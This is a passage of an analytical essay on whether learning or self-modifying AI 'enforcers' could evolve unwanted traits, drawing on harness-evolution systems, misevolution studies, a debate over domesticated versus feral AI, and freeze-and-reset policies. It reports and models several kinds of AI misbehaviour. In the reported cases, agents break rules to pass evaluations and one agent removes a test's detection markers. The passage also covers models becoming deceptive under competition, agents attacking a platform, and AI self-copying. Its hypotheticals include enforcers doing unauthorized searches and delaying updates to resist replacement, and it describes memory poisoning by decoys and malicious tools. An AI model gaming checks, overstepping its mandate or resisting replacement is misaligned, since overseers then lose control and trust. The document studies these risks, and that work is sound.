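In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers chose the benchmarks, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents, so Boudry treats it as a case of breeding. Some later systems give agents more control over how they change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that one of them, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

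The evolved code also kept working when the researchers changed the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the run, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. A harness is therefore easier than an adapter to keep using after its model is replaced. If an agency replaced a misbehaving enforcer's model but kept its harness, the misbehavior could continue.

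### Who picks the winners?

In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied selection to the harness of a Salesforce agent called Monet while keeping the underlying model frozen. They write that the "natural selection" in their title is "meant literally, not as a metaphor", meaning that harnesses survive based on their measured performance rather than being picked by hand.

DarwinX picks a parent harness, usually the one whose lineage has gained the most so far, and proposes a small addition to its prompts, skills, tools or code. It then runs the child several times on each task. If Δ_t is the change in the success rate on task t, the system calculates a net gain, g, and a total loss, R:

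g = Σ Δ_t

R = Σ max(−Δ_t, 0)

A child qualifies if g is above zero and R is no greater than a set tolerance, δ. Suppose an agency tested enforcers this way, with three runs against each kind of feral AI. A new harness catches each of two kinds in two of three runs. Its parent never caught the first kind and caught the second in all three runs. Then g is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and R is also 1/3, so the new harness qualifies if δ is at least 1/3. Both g and R would be the same even if the new harness made its extra catches by searching computers without authority.

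A model then reads the evidence and either promotes the child or reverts the change. Promoted children undergo further tests before they can influence later rounds. DarwinX can also merge harnesses that are good at different tasks, giving a child several parents without averaging weights.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the evolved harness raised the score of a frozen GPT-5.5 from 75.5 to 83.2 percent. On TerminalWorld, another such test, the score on practice tasks rose from about 50 to 100 percent. On 41 new tasks, however, the evolved harness solved 28 and the original solved 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agency that judged its enforcers by the cases used to select them could badly overestimate how well they would handle new cases.

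The largest gain came on WebArena-Infinity, which tests agents on ten web applications. The success rate, which counts successes obtained by breaking the rules as failures, rose from 43.5 to 93.0 percent. The original agent broke the rules in 293 attempts, for instance by accessing the evaluation system, while the evolved agent did so in 17. Selection for performance evidently doesn't have to make an agent cheat more. The evolved harness included instructions to work out what a task required, use the application's own functions and check the result, so the agent had less need for shortcuts. Zhang, Dai and colleagues caution that safeguards active during the runs may also have contributed. This result is encouraging for an enforcer only if lawful methods work at least as well as overreach.

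People wrote the selection rule and chose the benchmarks, most of which supplied their own automatic scoring. A language model scored the practice tasks on WebArena-Infinity. The skeptic's premise that people decide which models to copy is therefore only partly true of a system like DarwinX, where people define success but software selects the harness to copy.

### Keeping notes without making copies

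Continual Harness, introduced in a paper in May 2026, changes a single agent as it works and has no population of competing agents. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes a later version that plays ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent can edit its prompt, memory, skills and subagents (helpers for particular jobs). From time to time, and whenever the agent loses a game or completes a level, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises all four. The agent then continues without a restart.

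With a frozen Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Continual Harness scored 20.54 percent on the 25 public games, at a cost of $774. Hermes, another agent running on the same model, scored 8.25 percent and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but it needed about 15 times as many actions as a human on those levels, while Continual Harness needed about 1.5 times as many. Continual Harness used saved skills for 62 percent of its actions. Hermes rarely saved its programs and often wrote similar ones again.

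People designed the games and the scoring method, and the agent did not know how the scoring worked. There was also no selection among copies, because each game ran once and no run left successors. But the prompt, memory, skills and subagents are files that an operator could copy. If an agency ran a hundred enforcers with Continual Harness and started new ones from the best performer's files, Continual Harness would supply variation and inheritance, and the agency would supply selection.

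Karten also says the system is vulnerable to misleading evidence. Each entry in its memory has a confidence score from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the agent has repeatedly confirmed. These scores would help against honest mistakes but less against an opponent, because a feral AI could keep sending an enforcer the same kind of harmless decoy until the entry "programs with this name are safe" reached a 5.

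Continual Harness can also update the model as well as the harness, according to *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026). A habit could then begin as a note and later enter the weights, after which deleting the note would no longer remove it.

### Losing safety without changing the weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn through their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found safety losses through all four. In one experiment, a programming agent built on a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and summarizing strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its context, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code.

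In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had received. They then gave models a new case where copying the most successful past action would harm the user or the employer. For example, a medical agent learned that reassurance and deep breathing earned good feedback, and offered the same to someone who had been shot.

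In the workflow experiment, a program tried different ways of organizing an agent's work and kept the one that scored best on coding tasks. This is selection, again with a benchmark that people chose and no change to the weights. The table shows the results of these three experiments and the effect of adding a simple safety instruction to the prompt.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After the added instruction |
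|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of software repairs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past cases and feedback | Choices that harmed the user or employer | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow for coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Shao and colleagues also found problems with tools. They gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task where security mattered. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases, because the tool was flawed or they used a sound tool carelessly. When the researchers offered agents software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused it only 7.28 percent of the time. An instruction to check for safety first raised that to 69.0 percent. A feral AI could publish a useful-looking tool with hidden malicious code for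 an enforcer to adopt.

Enforcers could also lose safety more suddenly through memory than through changes to their weights. When models trained themselves on data they generated, safety declined gradually over many steps. In a simulated customer service job, an agent with frozen weights seemed stable until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it gave an unreasonable customer a refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety collapsed. An enforcer that passed a monthly inspection could change just as abruptly the next day, after one unauthorized search that happened to work.

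The results show that a model can lose much of its caution while its weights stay the same. They don't show how often an enforcer's notes would lead it to act wrongly, because these agents were not enforcers and the researchers had designed the 40 histories to tempt them.

### Finding and removing a change

Harness changes are much easier to inspect than weight changes. Zhang, Dai and colleagues could list the seven skills that evolution had added for Terminal-Bench 2.1, all of which involved checking work against the task's requirements or basing it on real tool results. A developer can't read a new habit directly from changed weights and usually has to infer it from the model's behavior.

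Even so, an inspector can read a change and miss its effect. The workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment made three attempts at each task and picked one. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to prefer detailed answers, and for harmful requests the detailed answers did more damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand. A large body of such code can be nearly as hard to audit as a set of weights, even if each file is readable.

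If an enforcer's weights have never changed, replacing the altered files with the old ones brings back the original enforcer. Fine-tuning can't be reversed this easily unless the developer kept the earlier weights. In one self-trained model, further safety training raised the share of safe replies only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the model's original level.

Finding every copy is difficult. A note of a hundred words takes up less than a kilobyte, so an enforcer could include it in a case report or a message. The agency might delete the note from one folder and miss it in fifty others unless it kept the kind of lineage records that Rana and Singh recommend. Deleting a note also doesn't change the conditions that produced it. If unauthorized searches still close cases faster, the same model may soon write the note again.

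### What freezing does and does not remove

Freezing an enforcer's weights stops test-time training, fine-tuning and pooled updates from changing it. It prevents the enforcer from picking up hidden traits by training on another model's output, and from gradually losing its safety training as its weights change. It also limits how capable the enforcer can become, because even a self-improving harness depends on the abilities of the model inside it, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

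That limit still allows large changes, since changes to the harness alone tripled one model's SWE-bench score and made another model far less cautious. A safety test of a frozen enforcer therefore applies only to the harness it had during the test. If the enforcer can rewrite its harness later, freezing its weights does not stop variation or inheritance.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators check the whole system around a model for five signs that it could evolve: it can replicate or start new instances; its prompts, tools or other parts persist and are passed on; something makes those parts vary; some variants do better than others; and the system can act on the outside world. An enforcer with frozen weights would show all but the first sign if it kept notes, rewrote its tools, competed on cases closed and searched other computers. The agency could add the first by starting new copies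 from the files of whichever enforcer had closed the most cases.

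## Does guided learning produce self-serving traits, or only the traits developers choose?

Once enforcers learn or keep notes, their copies can differ, so skeptics can no longer argue that natural selection has no variation to act on. They have to argue instead that people control the selection by choosing obedient enforcers to copy. Boudry and Friederich make the fullest case for this. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that enforcers will evolve a will to survive, but much weaker reason to doubt that they will evolve traits nobody chose. For example, a habit of exceeding the mandate could spread because it helps enforcers close cases.

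### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet, and Boudry and Friederich point out that a population can meet them and still evolve very differently from wild animals. They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the textbook case of natural selection. Its dimensions include how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success, and whether success depends on an individual's own qualities or on luck.

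Learning makes enforcers differ from the textbook case of natural selection in at least one way. Individuals in the textbook case inherit only from a few parents, but enforcers can also pick up traits from copies running at the same time, when they share notes or a developer merges their weights. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled like this. That doesn't necessarily make the population safer, because sharing can spread a bad habit faster than copying does. In the last section's example, a note reached all hundred enforcers in four days, although none of them left any successors.

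Boudry and Friederich care most about how far intelligent agents guide the process. Engineers can guide variation by making changes they expect to work, and selection by deciding which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more. Blind selection favors traits that help leave more offspring, and an instinct to stay alive and gather resources nearly always does. Breeders can favor the opposite traits, as they have with many dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because his conclusion would follow only if selection were blind.

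### Can a learning enforcer stay domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. A guard dog that learns to open the fridge has picked up a trait its breeder never wanted, but it remains domesticated as long as the breeder decides whether it has puppies. Likewise, an enforcer can learn unwanted traits after release and remain domesticated as long as people control whether it is copied. Their defense therefore fails only if enforcers start making unauthorized copies.

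But control comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. An agency whose software automatically starts new copies from the best performer would also fall in between, because people wrote the rule but nobody approves each copy. Biologists dispute the test itself. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Rana and Singh have a similar worry about AI, that regulators can't act on a distinction between controlled and uncontrolled evolution until it has measurable thresholds.

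People who have complete control over copying can still get traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin introduced natural selection in stages. He began with methodical selection, where breeders pursue a goal, then turned to unconscious selection, where they favor some animals without planning the result. The agency selected unconsciously when it copied its busiest enforcers and so spread unauthorized searches. OpenAI did much the same when it released a sycophantic model because trial users liked it.

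Still, an unwanted trait need not be self-serving. A self-serving trait would help an enforcer keep running or get copied, whatever its task. Unauthorized searches raise the agency's count of closed cases but don't benefit the enforcer itself. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish AI might work out what its developers select for and hide its selfishness. They answer that this reasoning is close to circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish.

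That seems right about hiding, but ordinary learning could produce the first step. Suppose an enforcer drops its open cases whenever it installs an update. Copies that put off updates will close more cases, so training on closed cases will reward the delay. The enforcer would then resist replacement, even though nobody bred it to survive and no blind selection took place.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

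Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a less reassuring view in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their ecosystem examples include Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such worlds have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception without a human choosing among the programs.

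Boudry treats the two scenarios as equivalent to his domesticated and feral AI. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his reply, says both sides think the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. Both also want to stop AI from reproducing on its own. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that he and his coauthors want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". The two sides disagree about how much protection breeding gives.

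When anyone can download and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry answers that countless farmers and dog owners produced the traditional breeds without a central plan, and that AIs are less likely to converge on a single selfish type if breeders want different things. This is a good answer where preferences differ, but buyers of enforcers would mostly share the goal of catching feral AIs quickly and cheaply. If overreach helps with that, many independent buyers could all favor it.

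Selection also continues after a company has finished training for docility, since a platform may then select for engagement and an adversary for offensive ability. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He says the harm comes from human aims, so calling the product selfish explains nothing. He has a point about the word "selfish", but an illegal search by an AI enforcer does the same harm whether the habit came from blind evolution or from targets an agency set carelessly.

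Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main objection to the comparison with animals is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the gap that keeps humans in charge. People have bred animals and crops for fur color, the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, none of which makes them harder to control. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He believes that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed in or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection".

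Unlike chess skill, an enforcer's skills would help it escape from a computer, because it would have to find weaknesses in networks and anticipate how an AI avoids capture. Those skills wouldn't give it a reason to escape, so Boudry's point about motives stands. But he leaves out the possibility that training rewards self-preservation by accident, as in the example of the delayed updates. In the earlier example of pooled feedback, a rewarded habit went from 1 percent of cases to half in about 110 updates, far fewer than thousands of generations.

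In July 2026, the journal published a letter from Boudry and a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* argues that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behavior. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an enforcer gets through 1,000 test cases without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a hundred copies each handling 100 cases a day would commit about 30 violations a day.

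The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say AI systems already show some skill at it. Boudry objects that their April paper gives no source for this, and attributes most apparent deception to language models' ability to continue a story. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might do. Müller and colleagues respond that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry's explanation is less reassuring about enforcers than about chatbots, because enforcers would constantly work in scenarios involving rogue AIs.

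Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, and of systems making unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behavior, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. An escaped enforcer would start with the traits it got from training. A commenter on Boudry's post noted that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, and are more likely to lick a person than bite one. An escaped enforcer might similarly keep some of its docility, but it would also keep its training as a hunter.

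### How fast could enforcers adapt?

The number of generations matters to this argument, and learning can sharply reduce it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a new environment. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behavior stays fixed and better-suited individuals gradually outnumber the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also create variants of themselves, decide how many to try, and keep the best one.

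In the model, every individual chooses between two actions, and the same action turns out to be right for all of them in a given generation. For enforcers, the kind of feral AI active in a given week might make it right for every copy to shut suspicious programs down at once, or right for every copy to wait. Let p be the probability that immediate shutdown is right, and f the share of copies that choose it. Copies that choose correctly all leave the same number of successors, and the others leave none. If every copy always chose immediate shutdown, the first week that called for waiting would wipe out the population. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p, and any other f reduces growth per generation by:

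p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the loss is 0.193 per generation. After ten generations, the population would typically be about 15 percent as large as one with the best f.

Lo and Zhao then simulated a change in which p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the loss, because the rare type first had to multiply. Lamarckian evolution, in which learning closed 10 percent of the remaining gap each generation, took 22 generations. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. At one generation a day, Darwinian evolution would take almost five months and agent-directed evolution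 less than a week.

This ranking holds in the long run only if learning is fast enough. The share of the gap that learning closes in each generation, λ, must satisfy:

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

Δ is the growth advantage of the better-suited type over the other. In the simulation Δ was 0.081, so λ had to exceed 0.078. When λ was 0.01, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than evolution without learning. Slow learning shrinks the differences that selection works on before the learning itself has achieved much.

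A developer who deletes what enforcers learn and chooses among fixed checkpoints is using a Darwinian process. Saving weights and pooling feedback makes the process Lamarckian, and it becomes nearly agent-directed when enforcers write and test their own changes. The model measures how fast a population reaches a target that already exists, so it doesn't show that enforcers would develop new drives in a week. It also assumes that every variant moves toward that target, though real modifications often don't.

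### What if the target is wrong?

Faster adaptation helps a developer only if the scoring rewards the right behavior. Lo and Zhao prove that when the scoring rewards the wrong behavior, the agent approaches that behavior as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner.

Suppose the right share of immediate shutdowns has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, but the scoring favors 0.9. With one variant per generation and the same settings as before, the enforcers' share would typically rise from 0.4 to 0.57, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.80 over four generations. With ten variants, it would reach about 0.87 by the fourth. The first generation is a real improvement, because 0.57 is close to 0.6. By the fourth, even with one variant, the enforcers do worse than they did at the start, although their scores have risen every time. A developer who checked real outcomes only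 once, early on, would conclude that the scoring worked.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying programming agents that Boudry counts as breeding. The system's researchers wanted to discourage agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. Selection by the researchers' own criterion favored an agent that disabled the check, a trait none of them had chosen. But that trait did nothing for the agent beyond raising its score.

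In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because individuals with the right behavior leave more successors in the real environment. This works only if some of them have survived, and there may be none left if a developer updates every enforcer from one checkpoint. Correction is also slow when the target is only slightly wrong. If the scoring favored 0.65 instead of 0.6, a well-behaved type that started as one in 10,000 individuals would need roughly 1,700 generations to make up half the population.

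### Task success against rule-keeping

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of model to study agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. In a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, agents that always put the task first leave the most successors, whatever objectives their developers gave them. If these agents move to an environment where people sometimes reward rule-keeping instead, their whole lineage dies out the first time people reward it.

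This would favor law-abiding enforcers, but only if people caught the violations, because the model counts what evaluators actually reward.

Brennan and colleagues relate the sandbox to the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent succeeded in the evaluation if it captured a flag, a piece of text hidden in a target program. For 30 to 40 percent of the targets, the intended route to the flag was closed. If developers copied only agents that captured flags, selection would favor agents that break rules to get them. Brennan and colleagues say the incident doesn't establish how those agents acquired their behavior.

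A developer might try to solve the problem by giving an enforcer fixed weights for catching feral AIs and for obeying its mandate. Let u_T measure how much is at stake in the task and u_C how much is at stake in the rule. If the two count equally, the chance of breaking the rule is:

1/(1 + e^(u_C − u_T))

When u_C is 3, the chance rises from 12 percent at a u_T of 1 to 95 percent at a u_T of 6. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dangerous feral AI could lead an enforcer of this kind to break a rule that people never want it to break.

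An agent can instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice. In the simplest version, it starts with an even chance of breaking a rule and updates that chance by counting. After h rounds in which people rewarded only rule-keeping, followed by n sandbox rounds that rewarded only the task, the chance is:

(1 + n)/(2 + h + n)

The table shows how long good conduct lasts in the sandbox. Brennan and colleagues calculated the figures for one copy, and the last column comes from applying their formula to a force of a hundred.

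| Earlier rounds that rewarded rule-keeping | Sandbox rounds until half the choices break the rule | Rounds until a first violation is likely, one copy | Rounds until a first violation is likely, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 4 |

Doubling enforcers' experience of good conduct doubles the time before their behavior reverses completely, but it delays the first violation much less, and that delay is even shorter in a large force. If an agency sent well-behaved enforcers back for practice hunts scored only on captures, it might see a violation after four rounds, even though nearly all the copies still followed the rule.

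These figures assume that the agent never forgets. If each round instead moves its chance of breaking the rule a tenth of the way toward whatever that round rewarded, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse its behavior, however long people have rewarded it for following the rule. Real enforcers might fall between these cases, since fine-tuning often makes networks forget earlier training. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks also suggested that the training target and the retention of experience both matter, though they caution that this doesn't establish how deployed language models behave.

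A built-in prohibition would avoid the problem, because no later training could reverse it. But if the prohibition turned out to be a mistake, later training couldn't correct it.

### Experiments on competitive and self-directed training

The closest experiments test chatbots and agents whose training or experience rewards success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9 percent, disinformation by 22.3 percent and populist rhetoric by 12.5 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent, promotion of harmful behavior by 16.3 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent.

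The misbehavior appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. This is strong evidence against the idea that guided learning produces only the traits people ask for. However, the lies helped the models sell products and win votes, and there is no sign that the models were trying to preserve or copy themselves. Boudry could reasonably treat the result like the cigarette example, since people chose to reward sales.

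*Moloch's Bargain* is also an imperfect guide to enforcers, because they succeed by catching an opponent rather than by persuading an audience, as sellers do. The comparison is closest when an enforcer's score depends on what people believe, as when an agency counts catches from its enforcers' own reports.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studies agents that adapt through experience after release, which is closer to an enforcer's situation. It tests two ways good behavior can erode. In one, an agent breaks a rule, earns a high reward, and becomes more likely to break it again. In the other, agents in a group copy violations that have worked for others. Models that started out aligned quickly lost much of the benefit of their alignment training and moved toward unaligned behavior. Current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

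The agents adopted strategies that the paper calls "self-interested", in the sense of earning more reward. That is different from trying to survive or reproduce. Like sharing notes, imitation doesn't require any agent to leave more successors than the others.

A direct test of self-serving traits would have to separate what helps an enforcer do its job from what helps it persist. Researchers could start many enforcers from one checkpoint in a closed network, let them learn, and start new copies from those that caught the most simulated feral AIs. Installing an update would interrupt an enforcer's open cases in only half of the runs. If enforcers came to delay updates only in those runs, the scoring would explain the habit, and the developer could remove the incentive. If the habit also spread in the other runs, where delay didn't help enforcers catch more AIs, Boudry and Friederich would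 find it much harder to explain.

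## Could enforcers be kept frozen, reset or synchronized, and at what cost?

An agency worried about what its enforcers might learn could freeze them so that they learn nothing. But their opponents would keep changing, so the enforcers would catch fewer of them over time. Nobody appears to have measured this decline for AI enforcers, but security researchers have measured it for programs that detect malware, botnets and fraud.

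### How quickly do fixed detectors decay?

For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four kinds of malware detector on apps from the first two years. The kind that did best on unseen apps from those two years missed less than 2 percent of the malicious ones, but it missed 51 percent of those from 2016 and 2017 and 64 percent of those from 2018 to 2025. Performance partly recovered between 2019 and 2022. On an older collection of apps, the same kind of detector got worse in the first year and then leveled off.

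The malware detector's false alarms stayed rare, but in a study of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), false alarms grew faster than misses. Malware on these computers often finds its controllers by generating large numbers of web addresses, which detectors try to distinguish from legitimate ones. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained detectors on addresses from 2017 to 2019. One neural network missed 7.0 percent of the malicious addresses from 2020 and 10.6 percent of those from 2025, while its false alarms rose from 2.3 to 7.1 percent. Legitimate addresses had changed too. In a typical year, new entries replace about a third of a list of the million most popular sites. A frozen enforcer could therefore get worse even if feral AIs did not change, because the harmless programs around it would differ more and more from those it was trained on.

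Retraining didn't help for long. Detectors trained on 2023 data started out with fairly low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) provides weaker evidence from payment fraud. A fixed detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored higher but also declined. The detector was poor to begin with, and fraud became rarer over most of that time, which tends to lower F1 by itself. A different type of model, trained on the same early data, showed no significant decline on a measure that doesn't depend on how common fraud is. How fast a frozen enforcer would decay thus depends heavily on its design and its opponents. After three years, it could be catching half as many violations as it did at first,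 or almost as many.

### Opponents that adapt to the enforcer

Malware authors also change their programs deliberately to escape detection. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanning services, read the results, and revise the code until no scanner detects it. This method would work well against frozen enforcers, because a trick that fooled one copy would probably keep working on all of them until the next release.

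Boudry accepts the warning about antibiotic resistance, which applies even to feral AIs that never study the enforcer. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 feral AIs, 990 are ordinary and ten are evasive. Each month, an enforcer catches 90 percent of the remaining ordinary ones and 10 percent of the evasive ones. After three months, about one ordinary AI and seven evasive ones are left. The enforcer's catch rate falls from 89 percent in the first month to 20 percent in the fourth, although the enforcer hasn't changed. The survivors can then copy themselves and rebuild the population.

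Feral AIs might also adapt faster than bacteria. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, a paper on cancer treatment, describes a widespread belief in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer when used to contain pests rather than eradicate them. Pests that the chemical can still kill compete with resistant ones and hold them back. But the paper also finds situations where standard aggressive treatment takes longer to fail than containment. An agency that tried containment on feral AIs would have to leave some easily caught ones running on other people's computers. These would hold back the evasive ones only if both kinds were competing for the same machines.

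### Four policies

An agency that wants both stability and good performance has roughly four options.

| Policy | Differences among copies | What new copies inherit | Performance against changing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights and the harness | Only in the task at hand | The released version | Falls until the next release |
| Learn locally and reset on a schedule | Grow until each reset | The original version, if resets also clear notes and tools | Improves between resets and drops after each one |
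| Pool what copies learn into one tested checkpoint | None in the weights, except during a rollout | Whatever the pooled update contains | Improves everywhere, after a delay for testing |
| Let local differences last but never copy from them | Grow indefinitely | The central version | Improves at each site, without help from other sites |

Freezing everything gives the strongest protection against selection among copies, but not against selection among successive versions. The other three policies allow enforcers to learn and are meant to control what happens to the resulting changes.

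An agency can also freeze only part of an enforcer. Lee and colleagues found that detectors given one brief update on the latest year's data generally worked better than detectors retrained from scratch each year. Their own detector had the highest F1 score in every year from 2020 to 2025, even though they froze most of it and updated only the final part, which decides whether an address is malicious.

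This suggests that a small learning component on a fixed base can keep up with a changing opponent. But the detector in this experiment learned from nearly perfect labels, which came from an archive built by reverse-engineering malware and generating the addresses the malware would use. An agency would know much less about the feral AIs its enforcers had missed.

### How often should an agency reset its enforcers?

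Frequent resets waste what enforcers learn but leave bad habits less time to develop. Suppose each enforcer in a force of 100 needs three days after a reset to relearn its site, and has a one in a thousand chance per day of picking up a habit of unauthorized searches. With weekly resets, the force spends 43 percent of its time relearning, and fewer than one enforcer on average has the habit by the last day before a reset. With monthly resets, the force spends 10 percent of its time relearning, and about three enforcers have the habit by the end. With resets every 90 days, it spends 3 percent of its time relearning, and about nine have the habit.

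These numbers depend on habits appearing at a steady rate. In Shao and colleagues' simulated customer service job, the agent seemed stable until its safety collapsed between rounds 50 and 60. Resetting it every 40 rounds would probably have prevented the collapse, but a reset every 100 rounds would have come too late. An agency would need long trials to find the safe interval for its own enforcers, and a new kind of opponent might change that interval.

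The interval between resets also limits selection. In the earlier example of the hundred enforcers, ten rounds of copying the most successful ones brought the risky type to 86.5 percent of the force. If the agency copies enforcers every night and resets them monthly, a habit can spread for about 30 rounds before it is reset. The agency could ban copying between resets, or reset so often that selection has little time to act.

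Feral AIs would keep their memories when enforcers were reset. If every copy reset at once, a feral AI could reuse an old trick and find the whole force unprepared. Staggering the resets would keep most of the force experienced at any given time. Before a reset, the agency could also extract a useful lesson, such as a rule for recognizing one kind of feral AI, then test it and give it to all the copies.

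An agency shouldn't rely on enforcers to reset themselves. If resets interrupt open cases, training on closed cases rewards enforcers for delaying resets, as in the example of the postponed updates. An outside system that replaces their weights, notes and tools at a fixed time removes the opportunity to delay.

### How much testing does a shared update need?

Pooling avoids the loss of experience at each reset, but an error in the shared checkpoint affects every site. Testing the checkpoint before release can catch the error, but it delays the update. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready. If an agency needs two days to collect examples of a new trick, one to train and four to test, feral AIs have a week to use the trick against every enforcer.

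The delay is longer if nobody notices the problem at first. An agency can't rely on tracking its enforcers' accuracy, because it may not learn for months which programs were hostile. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) cites the limits of performance-based methods for malware and instead looks for changes in the incoming data. An agency could likewise retrain its enforcers when the programs they examined began to look different. But this method would reveal only that something had changed, and a feral AI that closely imitated harmless software might not register as a change.

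Rare violations require the most testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that an updated enforcer exceeds its mandate in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, an agency needs about 30,000 test cases without a violation. If the agency has a hundred enforcers that each handle 100 cases a day, testing the update on ten of them takes a month, during which the other ninety use the old version. Testing it on all hundred takes only three days, but a serious flaw would reach every site at once. In both cases, the result depends on how well the agency can spot violations.

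An agency that compares each nightly update only with the previous night's version could miss gradual change. If it approves any update that raises the rate of unauthorized searches by no more than 0.1 percentage points, thirty updates could raise the rate by 3 points without any of them failing. Comparing every update with the original enforcer would reveal the accumulated change.

An agency might also want to know why an enforcer flagged a program, and it would need new explanations after each update. In Ozechi's experiment, explanations generated for an old fraud detector were consistently less accurate for its retrained successors than new explanations were. If the agency cleared an enforcer partly because its reasons for past decisions looked sound, that assessment would apply only to the version it had examined.

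### What the immune system shows

The human immune system fights evolving invaders by letting its own cells evolve. B cells are white blood cells that produce antibodies, the proteins that bind to invaders and mark them for destruction. During an infection, B cells multiply if their antibodies bind to the invader. Their antibody genes then mutate at roughly a million times the normal rate, and the cells whose antibodies bind best get more help to survive and divide. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold among these cells, and within weeks the body has much better antibodies.

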